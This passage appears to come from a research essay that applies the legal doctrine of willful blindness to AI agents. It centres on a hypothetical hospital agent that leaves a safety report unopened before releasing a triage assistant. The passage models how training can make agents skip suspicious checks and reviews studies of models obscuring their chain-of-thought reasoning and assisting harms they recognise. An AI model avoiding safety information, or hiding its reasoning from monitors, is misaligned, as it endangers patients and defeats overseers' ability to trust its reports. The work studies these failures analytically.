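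This reading requires more of a model than the goal-directed one. The model has to represent what it would come to know, for example that it would learn of a fault if it opened the report, and this representation has to contribute to its choice in the right way. Uncomfortably, the reading also implies that if the carrier in *Heredia* that finds a package leaking white powder leaves it closed purely to save time, it has not deliberately avoided learning what is inside, however obvious the contents are.

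### Intending ignorance and foreseeing it

Someone who skips a check in order not to know intends to stay ignorant, while someone who skips it because it is expensive only foresees that he will. In an example Simons has used, an arsonist doesn't want to know whether anyone in the house is likely to die in the fire, so she turns off a video feed that would show her that someone is. If she had turned it off to save electricity, she would have been just as ignorant, but only as a side effect.

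Ashton sets out criminal law's terms for this distinction. A person directly intends a result if it is his aim, and obliquely intends it if it is a side effect he knows is practically certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. English juries may treat this as intent, even in a murder trial, if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realized it.

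A person directly intends the means they use to reach a goal, even if they would have preferred to do without them. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a hospital agent that needed to stay ignorant to complete the release would directly intend its ignorance, even if it didn't value ignorance for its own sake.

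One argument for counting ignorance that a person foresees but doesn't intend as a way "to avoid learning" comes from Gideon Yaffe, whom Simons quotes. Yaffe thinks that failing to inquire can sometimes show as much disregard for other people as a knowing crime does. That might be true of someone who skips a safety check to save a dollar. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds the practical worry that a narrow definition of intent lets an algorithm's unacceptable results pass as unintended side effects.

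The argument against seems stronger. Anyone who leaves a report closed can be practically certain of not learning what is in it. If foreseeing that ignorance were enough, everyone who suspected a fact and skipped an available check would meet the deliberate-avoidance requirement. The requirement would then do almost nothing to separate willful blindness from recklessness, which is largely what the Supreme Court introduced it to do. The wording also suggests an aim, since "to" normally introduces one. A Minnesota statute on environmental crimes, which Simons quotes, has a similar phrase, "affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information". The carrier that ignores leaking powder to save time may still be reckless, and a legislature can punish that.

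Ashton's definition of direct intent shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of ignorance. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, was able to observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that some other available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this clause with the example of a man who points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, and who can hardly deny that he aimed to do harm. But an agent is always less likely to stay ignorant if it opens a report than if it doesn't, so under this clause every skipped check is an attempt to stay ignorant, even if the agent skips it to save a few seconds.

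### The unopened report as a calculation

Two other formal definitions separate the reasons for an act from its side effects by asking what the agent would do if the result were no longer at stake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the act made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues build on their work. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the outcome too. The central condition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

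E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y held as it would be under π)

Here π is what the agent did, π′ is something else it could have done, U is its utility (a number for how well things turn out by its own standards), and E is the expected value given its beliefs. Y is the set of outcomes being tested. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no outcome can be removed from it without breaking the condition. This excludes side effects. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

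For the hospital agent, π is releasing the triage assistant without opening the report, π′ is opening the report first, and Y is the agent's ignorance of the finding. Suppose four agents each think there is a 60% chance that the report confirms a dangerous fault, and each score 10 for a completed release and 0 for a cancelled one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

- One agent would release the assistant whatever the report said, but opening the report takes time that costs it 1 point.
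- Another can open the report for free but would have to cancel if it read of a fault.
- A third can also open it for free and would release the assistant regardless, but loses 8 points if it does so after reading of a fault. It therefore wants deniability.
- For the last, the hospital's software cancels the release as soon as anyone opens the report, whatever the report says.

| Agent | Skip the report | Open it | Open it, but certain to learn nothing | Does it intend ignorance? |
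|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 10 | 9 | 9 | No |
| Would have to cancel | 10 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Wants deniability | 10 | 5.2 | 10 | Yes |
| Opening cancels the release | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |

The definition compares the "skip" column with the column in which ignorance is guaranteed. The time-saver would still rather skip a report that told it nothing, so ignorance isn't its reason for skipping. The agent that would have to cancel loses nothing by opening such a report, so ignorance was its reason. Ward and colleagues' full definition also identifies the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. For this agent, opening the report would be as good as skipping it even if ignorance were guaranteed only when the report confirms a fault, so it intends to miss only bad news.

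An agent can have more than one motive for leaving a report unopened. Suppose that opening it takes time, which loses the agent 1 point, and that the agent would also have to cancel if it read of a fault. Leaving the report unopened is worth 10. Guaranteeing ignorance raises the value of opening only to 9, and guaranteeing that no time is lost raises it only to 4. If each outcome had to make opening as good by itself, the agent would intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same problem in the case of Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would plant it for either death alone, so a simple test implies that he intended neither. Their solution, which Ward and colleagues keep, is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that together make the alternative as good. Guaranteeing both ignorance and the saved time raises the value of opening to 10,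 so the agent intends both, and the saved time does not excuse its ignorance.

The result depends on how the case is modeled. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a puzzle in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. The bystander intends only to hit the man if hitting and killing him are separate events in the model, but intends to kill him if they are one event. A lawyer defending the hospital agent might likewise say that it meant only to keep a file closed, and that its ignorance was a side effect. In the table, this defense works only for the agent whose release is cancelled whatever it reads. The result also depends on which alternative the agent's choice is compared with. If the only alternative were to cancel the release without looking, none of the four agents would intend its ignorance.

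The calculation also separates intending ignorance from Simons's further test, being willing to go ahead with full knowledge. The time-saver would have released the assistant even if it had known of the fault, but it doesn't intend to be ignorant. The agent that would have to cancel intends to be ignorant, but would have cancelled the release if it had known of the fault. Only the agent that wants deniability meets both tests. It is also the closest to the person Glanville Williams describes, who wants to be able to deny knowledge.

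None of this shows which agent a real model resembles. The calculation requires the agent's beliefs and utilities, which no one can read directly from a language model. In practice, researchers would have to rely on behavioral tests instead, which have the weakness shown in the C-4 example.

### Self-deception and avoidance without a plan

People often avoid unwelcome facts without deciding to. The closest human precedent for this is self-deception, in which a person typically meets evidence for something he badly wants to be false and ends up believing it is false. Philosophers called intentionalists think people can do this on purpose, but a person would apparently have to know the truth to hide it from himself. Davidson accepted something close to this. In Lynch's summary of his account, the self-deceiver believes both the unwelcome truth and its opposite. According to an abstract on PhilArchive,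 intentionalists commonly assume that people deceive themselves by controlling which evidence they attend to. Lynch doubts that this can work when the person already knows about the evidence he is trying to ignore.

Alfred Mele argues that people can deceive themselves without a plan to do so. A man who wants to believe that his business is healthy may notice good news more readily and look harder for faults in bad news. His wish biases how he handles the evidence, though each step can seem to him like ordinary reasoning. According to Lynch, most philosophers now agree that self-deceivers of this kind don't intentionally give themselves a false belief.

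Lynch argues that willful ignorance differs from self-deception because it is always intentional. His main example is the Nazi minister Albert Speer. In his memoirs, Speer wrote that a friend warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp, and that he asked no questions because he did not want to know what was happening there. Others dispute that Speer knew so little, but Lynch takes him at his word for the sake of argument. Speer's account involves no paradox, because he suspected the truth, saw that he could find out, and chose not to. If he had persuaded himself that his friend was easily shocked and that nothing serious was going on, he would have moved from willful ignorance to self-deception.

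Lynch also contrasts Speer with a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. The doctor is to blame for his ignorance, but he didn't want it, and he wasn't doing other things in order to stay ignorant.

In Lynch's full analysis, a person is willfully ignorant of a truth if he has a justified suspicion of it, knows of some step that would settle the matter, and could take that step without excessive burden. He must also avoid the step because he does not want to know, and it must be at least arguable that he ought to know. The hospital agent's situation fits most of this. The test logs would justify a suspicion, one command would open the report, and whoever releases a triage system arguably ought to know whether it is safe. Apart from whether a model can suspect anything, the open question is whether the agent left the report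 closed because it did not want to know.

A model's avoidance may be more like Mele's bias than Speer's decision. Training might leave the model slightly less inclined to look where bad news tends to be, without it representing ignorance as a goal. Lynch suggests, without fully defending the idea, that the self-deceiver's fault may be similar to negligence. If so, the human precedent counts against treating such a bias as deliberate avoidance. The case for calling it deliberate may be even weaker for a model, because Mele's self-deceiver is influenced by a present wish, whereas a model's bias might be left over from past scores with nothing like a wish behind it.

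The functional reading could still count this bias as deliberate, but for people, that verdict would then depend on how self-deception evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* raises the question of whether evolution selected for self-deception or produced it as an accidental by-product. It would be strange if biologists had to answer that question before anyone could say whether a particular man had deliberately avoided the truth about his business.

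### The conscious-choice reading

Charlow's definition, Husak and Callender's, and the jury instruction in *Jewell* explicitly require a conscious purpose or desire. Lynch's view is close to theirs but less strict. He thinks people who avoid finding something out must be aware that they don't know it. He also thinks they can be fully aware of their own willful ignorance, but he doesn't say they must be.

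"Conscious" could mean that the person has access to his purpose, so that he can state it, reason about it and reconsider it, or it could mean that choosing not to know feels like something to him. The law presumably requires only access, since jurors cannot check what a defendant's choice felt like. If a model wrote in its chain of thought that the report might force it to cancel, and then decided not to look, that could be some evidence of access, although what a model writes is not always what drives its behavior. If the law required felt experience, the question could not be answered at present, because there is no accepted way to find out whether a language model has any.

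Habit is a problem for this reading, even for humans. Imagine a courier who decided ten years ago never to look inside a parcel and no longer thinks about it. Today he picks up a box that smells strongly of marijuana, realizes what is probably in it, and drives off without considering whether to look. He made no conscious choice about looking in this box, so on the conscious-choice reading he didn't deliberately avoid learning what was in it. Yet he seems hardly less guilty than a beginner who thinks it over each time and decides not to look.

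A defender of the reading can answer that the courier did make a choice, ten years ago, and that today's behavior carries it out. This answer would not work for a model that acquired its habit in training, because the model never made such a choice. If anyone did, it was the developers, when they decided what to reward.

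## How training produces avoidance

A model can learn to leave safety reports closed if opening them tends to lower its score in training, even if no developer intends this. A toy model with one adjustable number shows how this can happen.

### How a lower score makes looking fade

Suppose the model meets the same choice many times in training: it can look at a report or skip it. Let p be its chance of looking, and let t be the number that sets this chance:

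p = sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function turns any number t into a probability p, here the probability that the model looks. When t is 0, the model looks half the time. A large positive t brings p close to 100%, and a large negative t brings it close to 0%. A real model has billions of parameters, but training adjusts them on the same principle.

Let R_look be the average score of attempts that look, and R_skip the average score of attempts that skip. The expected reward is then:

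p × R_look + (1 − p) × R_skip

Training moves t in whichever direction raises the expected reward. The gradient is how fast the expected reward changes as t rises. A small rise in t raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and every bit of probability that moves from skipping to looking changes the expected reward by R_look − R_skip. So the gradient is:

p(1 − p)(R_look − R_skip)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, whether t rises or falls depends only on which option scores higher. If looking scores lower, t falls and the model looks less often. This happens whether looking scores lower because opening the report uses up time or because it turns up a fault that forces the model to cancel the task.

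The factor p(1 − p) also affects how easily the model can unlearn avoidance. It is 0.25 when the model looks half the time but only about 0.02 when it looks in 2% of attempts. If training later began to reward looking, a model that looks in 2% of attempts would at first relearn it at about a thirteenth of the speed of one that looks half the time.

In practice, developers estimate the difference in scores by comparing attempts. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) describes a common method. The software collects a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose four attempts look and score 0.7, while four others skip looking and score 0.8. The adjusted scores are −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the gap were only 0.01. Even a tiny penalty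 for looking can therefore train a model not to look if nothing else separates the scores.

### When only bad news costs points

To resemble a willfully blind person, a model has to skip specifically the reports it has reason to worry about, since skipping every report would merely be careless.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer trains the hospital agent on many releases, and the test logs sometimes hint at a fault. Skipping the report always earns a reward of 0.8. When suspicion is low, reading it earns 0.9 because it contains details that help with the release. When suspicion is high, reading it earns only 0.4 on average because discovering a harm stops the task.

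If the model's calculations respond to warning signs in the logs, training can make the agent more likely to look in some situations than in others. If the chance of looking starts at 50%, the gradient is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.025 when suspicion is low and 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.1 when it is high. The agent learns to check the cases that seem harmless and skip the suspicious ones, and at first it learns to skip four times as fast as it learns to check.

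The scores could arise if a clean report lets the agent finish with 0.9 and a report of a fault ends the task with 0. If the chance of a fault is q, looking scores 0.9 × (1 − q) on average, so an average of 0.4 corresponds to a q of about 56%. Looking beats the 0.8 for not looking only when q is below about 11%. Training would therefore produce an agent that checks routinely when a fault is unlikely and stops checking once a fault becomes a serious possibility.

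The agent now behaves like the exporter in *Tantchev*, who scrutinized other goods but never looked inside the containers. A jury that saw only the agent's record could infer in the same way that it avoided knowledge on purpose. But the explanation of how training produced this behavior doesn't involve an aim of not knowing. Bad news lowered the score, so training made the actions that led to it less likely.

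This result depends on the agent being able to tell the cases apart. If it had to look with the same probability in every case, it would learn to skip every report once more than a fifth of the cases were suspicious. The result also depends on the developer's choice of a scoring rule that leaves out the harm. If a faulty release also scored 0, then at a 56% chance of a fault, skipping would score about 0.36 on average and looking would still score 0.4, so the agent would learn to look.

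### What reward has done to real models' checking

In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, an agent looked less closely as training went on. The agent could zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about the positions of objects in it. They rewarded only correct answers and excluded attempts that ran too long, so that these wouldn't count as failures. Even so, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 training steps, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. A bonus for zooming kept the agent zooming but improved accuracy only slightly. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favors direct answers because these involve fewer steps, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

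Rewarding correct answers can also increase tool use. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward raised tool use by up to 65% over the course of training in models solving mathematics problems. Adding a reward for efficiency cut the larger model's tool calls by 60.7% without reducing its accuracy. The formula allows for both results because whether tool use rises or falls depends on whether attempts that use the tool score higher than those that don't.

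Developers sometimes deliberately discourage models from searching. *LightSearcher* (2025) describes penalties for tool use as an existing remedy for models that search too much. Such a penalty can also make a model skip useful checks. In a comparison by *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, an earlier technique that penalized tool calls led to a 14.2% drop in correct answers.

A model can lose the inclination to look even if no attempt to look ever scored badly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-VL was trained without access to a zoom tool. Its use of the tool dropped sharply, even on questions it got wrong without the tool. A newer model already familiar with zooming showed no such drop.

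None of these experiments gave the model a harm to discover. They are good evidence that reward can change how often a model looks, but they don't show a real model learning to skip only the suspicious cases.

### Habit or goal

If training produced an agent that skips suspicious reports, the agent might skip them out of habit or to achieve a goal. Psychologists who study animals distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. According to *Investigating habits*, the test goes back to work by Adams, Dickinson and Balleine.

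In the classic version of the test, an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then pairs the food with a drug that causes nausea, so the animal no longer wants it. When the animal returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. If it presses less than before, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it keeps pressing, the lever itself is triggering a habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that animals tend to press less after moderate training and to keep pressing after extensive training.

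Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people by telling them it no longer has value. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants played a game in which they collected coins. After 200 rounds they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so those coins were worthless, although each attempt to collect one still cost a cent. Anyone playing for the money should have stopped trying to collect them.

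Researchers could test the hospital agent in much the same way. They would leave its parameters unchanged and add a notice to its context saying that a separate team now handles any fault in a report, and that the release counts as complete either way. Finding a fault would then no longer lower the agent's score. If the agent had been skipping suspicious reports to protect its score, it should start opening them at once. If it kept skipping them, that would suggest the skipping was a habit.

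The toy agent would fail this test because it consists of two probabilities, which no notice could change without further training. A language model might pass, because it has learned a lot about cause and effect in pretraining. Reward could strengthen a direct link between worrying logs and skipping, or it could strengthen a calculation that bad news would stop the release. Both would raise the score by the same amount, so we can't tell from the gradient which one training produced.

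In a devaluation test, weak knowledge of consequences can look like habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless. This looks like habit, but the patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome, and that may be why they kept responding. Similarly, the hospital agent might keep skipping because it hadn't connected the notice with the report. Researchers would need to ask it separately what it expected to happen if it opened the file.

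A weak devaluation can cause a related error by making goal-directed actions look like habits, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. An agent that doubted the notice would have a good reason to carry on as before.

An agent that did start opening the reports might have taken the notice as a hint that the user wanted them opened. Schulz and Scheuber think behavior alone is weak evidence, because a model can solve a simple task in many ways and may reproduce what it has read about habits. They propose switching off the internal link between cue and response and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to consequences again. This would work only if researchers could find that link and separate it from the rest of the model.

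The amount of training also doesn't reliably show whether a behavior has become a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al.) reports five experiments in which extensive practice failed to create habits in people.

Some trained behavior in models outlasts the reward for it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded first for using tools and then only for correct answers. It kept making about three to five tool calls per question, while a model trained only for correct answers made about one. This looks like a habit, but the tools may still have been helping the model answer. A devaluation test would have made the tools useless to see whether the model kept calling them.

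### What triggers the skipping and what set it up

Dretske (2004), *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that are easy to confuse here. A triggering cause is the event just before an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever made that event produce that effect. Ludwig (1993), *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with Dretske's thermostat example. A drop below 68 °F triggers the heater, but the temperature doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It does so because someone wired it that way earlier.

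For the hospital agent, the worrying logs are the triggering cause of the skipping, and training is the structuring cause. Dretske thought such a learning history could give a system genuine beliefs and desires. On his account, as Ludwig presents it, an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behavior because of what it indicates. The agent's internal response to the logs might therefore be a belief that they contain warning signs, which is at least close to suspicion.

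Dretske's account of desire gives less support to the claim that the agent avoided the report deliberately. He identified a desire for a result with that result's tendency to strengthen the behavior that produced it. The high score for a completed task strengthened the skipping. So even on a theory that counts learned dispositions as desires unusually readily, the agent apparently wants the score, and staying ignorant is just how it came to get that score.

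Ludwig objects that when we ask why someone acted, we aren't asking for a learning history. He imagines a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We could still say that this person opened a window because he wanted fresh air, although he never learned to open windows. An explanation of an action should also show what the agent took to be a reason for it. The reward history explains why the hospital agent tends to skip suspicious reports, but it doesn't show that the agent took anything to be a reason for skipping this one.

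The same objection counts against the functional reading. Suppose engineers happened to type in exactly the parameters that training had produced. The typed agent and the trained agent would skip the same reports because of the same internal processes. But on the functional reading, only the trained agent would be avoiding the reports deliberately, because only it has the right history. That seems wrong if "deliberately" is supposed to describe how an agent acts now.

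Ludwig also points out that a belief can lead to different behavior depending on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted him might hit you, plot against you or do nothing. If worrying logs only made the hospital agent skip a file, its internal response to them would be more like the thermostat's than like a suspicion. The case for calling it a suspicion would be stronger if the same internal state also made the agent advise a nurse to double-check the triage assistant's ratings.

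### How training changes what models write

If the agent had a reason for skipping the report, its chain of thought may not reveal it, because training also changes what models write there and in their answers.

Some developers discourage certain phrases directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words that signal reflection, used when a model is supposed to answer without reasoning at length. On mathematics problems near the end of training, the average response contained 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Responses were also much shorter with the penalty, but the words were rarer even relative to length. It is unclear from these counts whether the model had stopped checking its work or only stopped writing that it was checking.

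Rewarding correct answers can instead lead a model to check more. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model rewarded only for correctness and format used more and more words about checking. It often kept checking after it had reached the right answer.

Graders may also prefer responses that leave out what influenced the model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added misleading cues to exam questions, such as a professor's opinion. When that opinion changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained for extended reasoning. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models often use a grader that scores the whole response. When Chua and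 Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a grader, it preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the graders that developers used.

Penalizing the content of a chain of thought is riskier. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited in Howe and Carroll's *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), found that models can respond by learning to obscure their reasoning.

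Howe and Carroll's experiment shows that training can distort stated reasoning even when nobody is trying to suppress it. They rewarded a small Llama model for behavior such as complying with harmful requests or choosing risky options, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and wrote more justifications that played down the harm or the conflict. Another language model rated how strained the reasoning was, and its ratings were within one point of a human author's in 46 of the 50 cases checked. Howe and Carroll note that such a chain of thought could still faithfully record how the model reached its answer, if the reasoning itself was biased. A model that reasoned this way would be a lot like Mele's self-deceiving businessman.

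It is also hard to make a model's chain of thought more reliable through rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training can make a model more accurate without making its answers depend more on its written reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that rewarding a model for relying on its written reasoning did not measurably improve faithfulness. One explanation is that the model could earn the reward as long as it relied on some reasoning text being present, whatever the text contained.

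So if the hospital agent's chain of thought contains no decision to stay ignorant, the agent may never have made one, or training may have discouraged it from writing such decisions down.

### Which readings a learned disposition can meet

A purely learned disposition can meet the functional reading if looking lowered the model's score because it turned up bad news. Schulz and Scheuber recommend a kind of control that could test this, in which a copy of the model goes through the same history with the one crucial feature removed. Here, the developer would train a copy of the hospital agent on reports that contain no findings. If the copy also learned to skip reports when the logs looked worrying, something other than the findings must have lowered the score for looking, and the habit would fail the functional reading. Qwen2.5-VL's reluctance to zoom also fails it, because no attempt at zooming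 had scored badly in that training.

The goal-directed reading requires more than a reward history. If an agent keeps skipping reports once bad news no longer carries a penalty, it doesn't meet this reading, even if its behavior used to track its suspicions closely. An agent that stops skipping them right away might meet it, even if both agents were trained with exactly the same rewards.

Neither the reward history nor a successful devaluation test would establish the intention reading. An agent could avoid opening a worrying report because it expects that doing so tends to end the task, without representing that it would learn something from the report. The conscious-choice reading is even harder to establish, because a disposition can operate without the agent choosing whether to know. Training might still produce an agent that represents its own ignorance as useful and chooses it, but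 to show this, researchers would need evidence of what happens inside the agent when it encounters the worrying logs.

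## Turning away from a suspicion inside the model

Psychological avoidance, which the Seventh Circuit accepts but finds hard to prove, happens entirely in the mind. To avoid knowledge this way, the hospital agent would need an active suspicion, while working on the release, that the triage assistant is unsafe, and something in its processing would have to turn away from that suspicion because of its content. If the suspicion fades only because the agent has moved on to another file, that isn't avoidance.

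### Active and dormant suspicions

Philosophers call a belief occurrent if a person is thinking about it at the time, and dispositional if the person isn't thinking about it but could bring it to mind very quickly if asked. Simons uses examples of several drivers to show that it is unclear which kind of belief the law requires for knowledge.

One driver puts a loaded gun in his briefcase for target practice later, and minutes afterwards police stop him for speeding. He wasn't thinking about the gun, but he still seems to be carrying it knowingly. If he had loaded it a year ago and forgotten about it, he would not be carrying it knowingly. Another driver keeps pace with the traffic and never looks at her speedometer. She knows that almost all drivers speed, but she doesn't think about it, so she never concludes that she is speeding too. Simons leaves open whether she speeds knowingly. A third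 driver gets so absorbed in a conversation that he hits a pedestrian, although he knows that conversations distract him. Simons hesitates to call him reckless, because by the same reasoning almost all careless inattention might count as reckless.

A dormant suspicion might therefore satisfy the first requirement of willful blindness, but it can't be enough for mental avoidance, because a person can't push away a thought he isn't having. The driver with the gun in his briefcase, for example, isn't suppressing anything.

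A suspicion in a language model is active if the current calculation represents the danger in a way that can influence what the model does next. It is dormant if the model would work out the danger only when asked. Asking the hospital agent whether the assistant is safe doesn't distinguish the two, because the question enters the context and may create the suspicion it was meant to detect, as when a passenger asks the second driver how fast she is going.

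### Naming a harm in one prompt and assisting with it in another

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) measured behavior that looks like turning away from a suspicion. The study used 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of harm, including human trafficking and surveillance. Bugaud gave five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, two versions of every scenario. One was a request to identify the harm and recommend protections, with the model in a role such as auditor. The other was a request to help commit the harm and avoid detection. Each prompt ran three times, for 4,200 responses in all.

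Another language model scored the responses on five-point scales. Bugaud counted a model as showing "hypocrisy" on a scenario if it scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in the first version and at least 3 for harmful guidance in the second. The rate was 4% for trafficking, 39% for labor abuses, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. No human checked the scores, though in a sample of 140, a second model agreed with the first about 95% of the time on whether the response gave harmful guidance.

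Closed commercial models assisted much less often. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with an average of 0.2% of the harmful requests and GPT-4.1 with 12.6%. Bugaud accessed these models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and filters, which may explain some of the refusals.

The gap doesn't show avoidance, mainly because the two versions were separate conversations. A model that names the harm when asked to may never have represented it when asked to design the system. The auditor's prompt also states that there is a harm to find, so a good answer shows at most a dormant suspicion. The hypocrisy rate largely follows how often the models assisted at all, which ranged from 14.7% for trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance. If models can usually name a harm when told to look for one, the rate is mostly another measure of compliance.

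The request itself described the plan, so a model also had little left to avoid learning. A model that saw what was wrong with the plan and helped anyway would resemble a person who acts with knowledge.

Bugaud lists five possible explanations for the pattern but does not test them. One is that models might refuse because of particular words, such as "bribe", while surveillance requests tended to use engineering language. Another is that models might be less likely to refuse a user who claims to be a city official. None of the five involves a model suppressing a suspicion. To find out whether a suspicion was active, researchers would have to look inside the model while it handled the harmful request.

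### Reading harm from a model's activations

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests tend to produce points in one region and harmless requests in another, the direction from the center of one region to the center of the other represents the difference between the two kinds of request.

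A probe is a simple calculation that reads such a difference from the activations. It shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To check, researchers can add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether its behavior changes.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both methods on three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. This let the researchers compare the activations at the end of the instruction with those just before the answer. At each point they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored the activations h of any other request:

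score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones.

The models' mistakes were the most informative. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model later accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it later refused mostly scored as harmless. Just before the answer, the score instead matched whether the model was about to refuse. The models seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

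Steering experiments supported this. Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer toward "Certainly", so it changed the model's judgment of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it mostly just made the model produce words of refusal.

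Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that a model can register a harm and go ahead anyway, although it doesn't always register the harm. When the researchers used the score as a detector, it flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. They had not tuned the cutoff, so the detector may have missed some harms that the model had registered. In other cases, the model may not have registered the harm.

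None of this is suppression by the model. Fine-tuning weakened the connection between harmfulness and refusal but left the representation of harmfulness in place. Persuasive wording from a user sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, but the wording caused that drop, not a suspicion the model already had. Representing a request as harmful also falls short of believing that a particular fact, such as a fault in a triage system, is highly probable.

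### Suspicions that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, looks for a narrower group of representations, the ones a model is ready to put into words. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on an average over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

This measures how much a small change in one layer's activations changes the last layer's activations, at the same token or a later one. The researchers can use it to work out which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

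In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often picked out words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It showed the model noticing a bug in code it was reading, and treating suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. In a model that the researchers describe as disposed to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Safety concerns sometimes appeared while a model was still reading the user's message. The lens might therefore reveal that the hospital agent suspected a fault while reading the test logs, even if the agent never wrote that down.

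These representations account for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, but they largely control what it can report. The researchers split their representation of each concept into the part the lens finds and the remainder, then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the part the lens finds for another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked these representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

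One experiment comes close to separating active beliefs from dormant ones. The model read the same passage after one of two questions. When the question was which word came next, the model chose one in the right tense, but no word for the tense appeared in the lens. When the question was when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model was reading. The model used information about the tense both times, but only the second question brought that information into a form the model could put into words.

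The hospital agent might react to worrying logs in a similar way. The logs could make it less likely to open the report even if the thought that the assistant is unsafe never reached that form. It would be hard to call that an active suspicion, and harder to say that the agent turned away from one. But the lens could also miss a real suspicion, because it finds only concepts that match a single token and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers.

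### Telling a model what not to think about

If a suspicion does form, the model must also be able to turn away from it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can control what they represent. He asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word.

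Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. When told not to, most still represented it above the normal level. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation was gone by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on what the model wrote. When prompts merely mentioned the word, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent.

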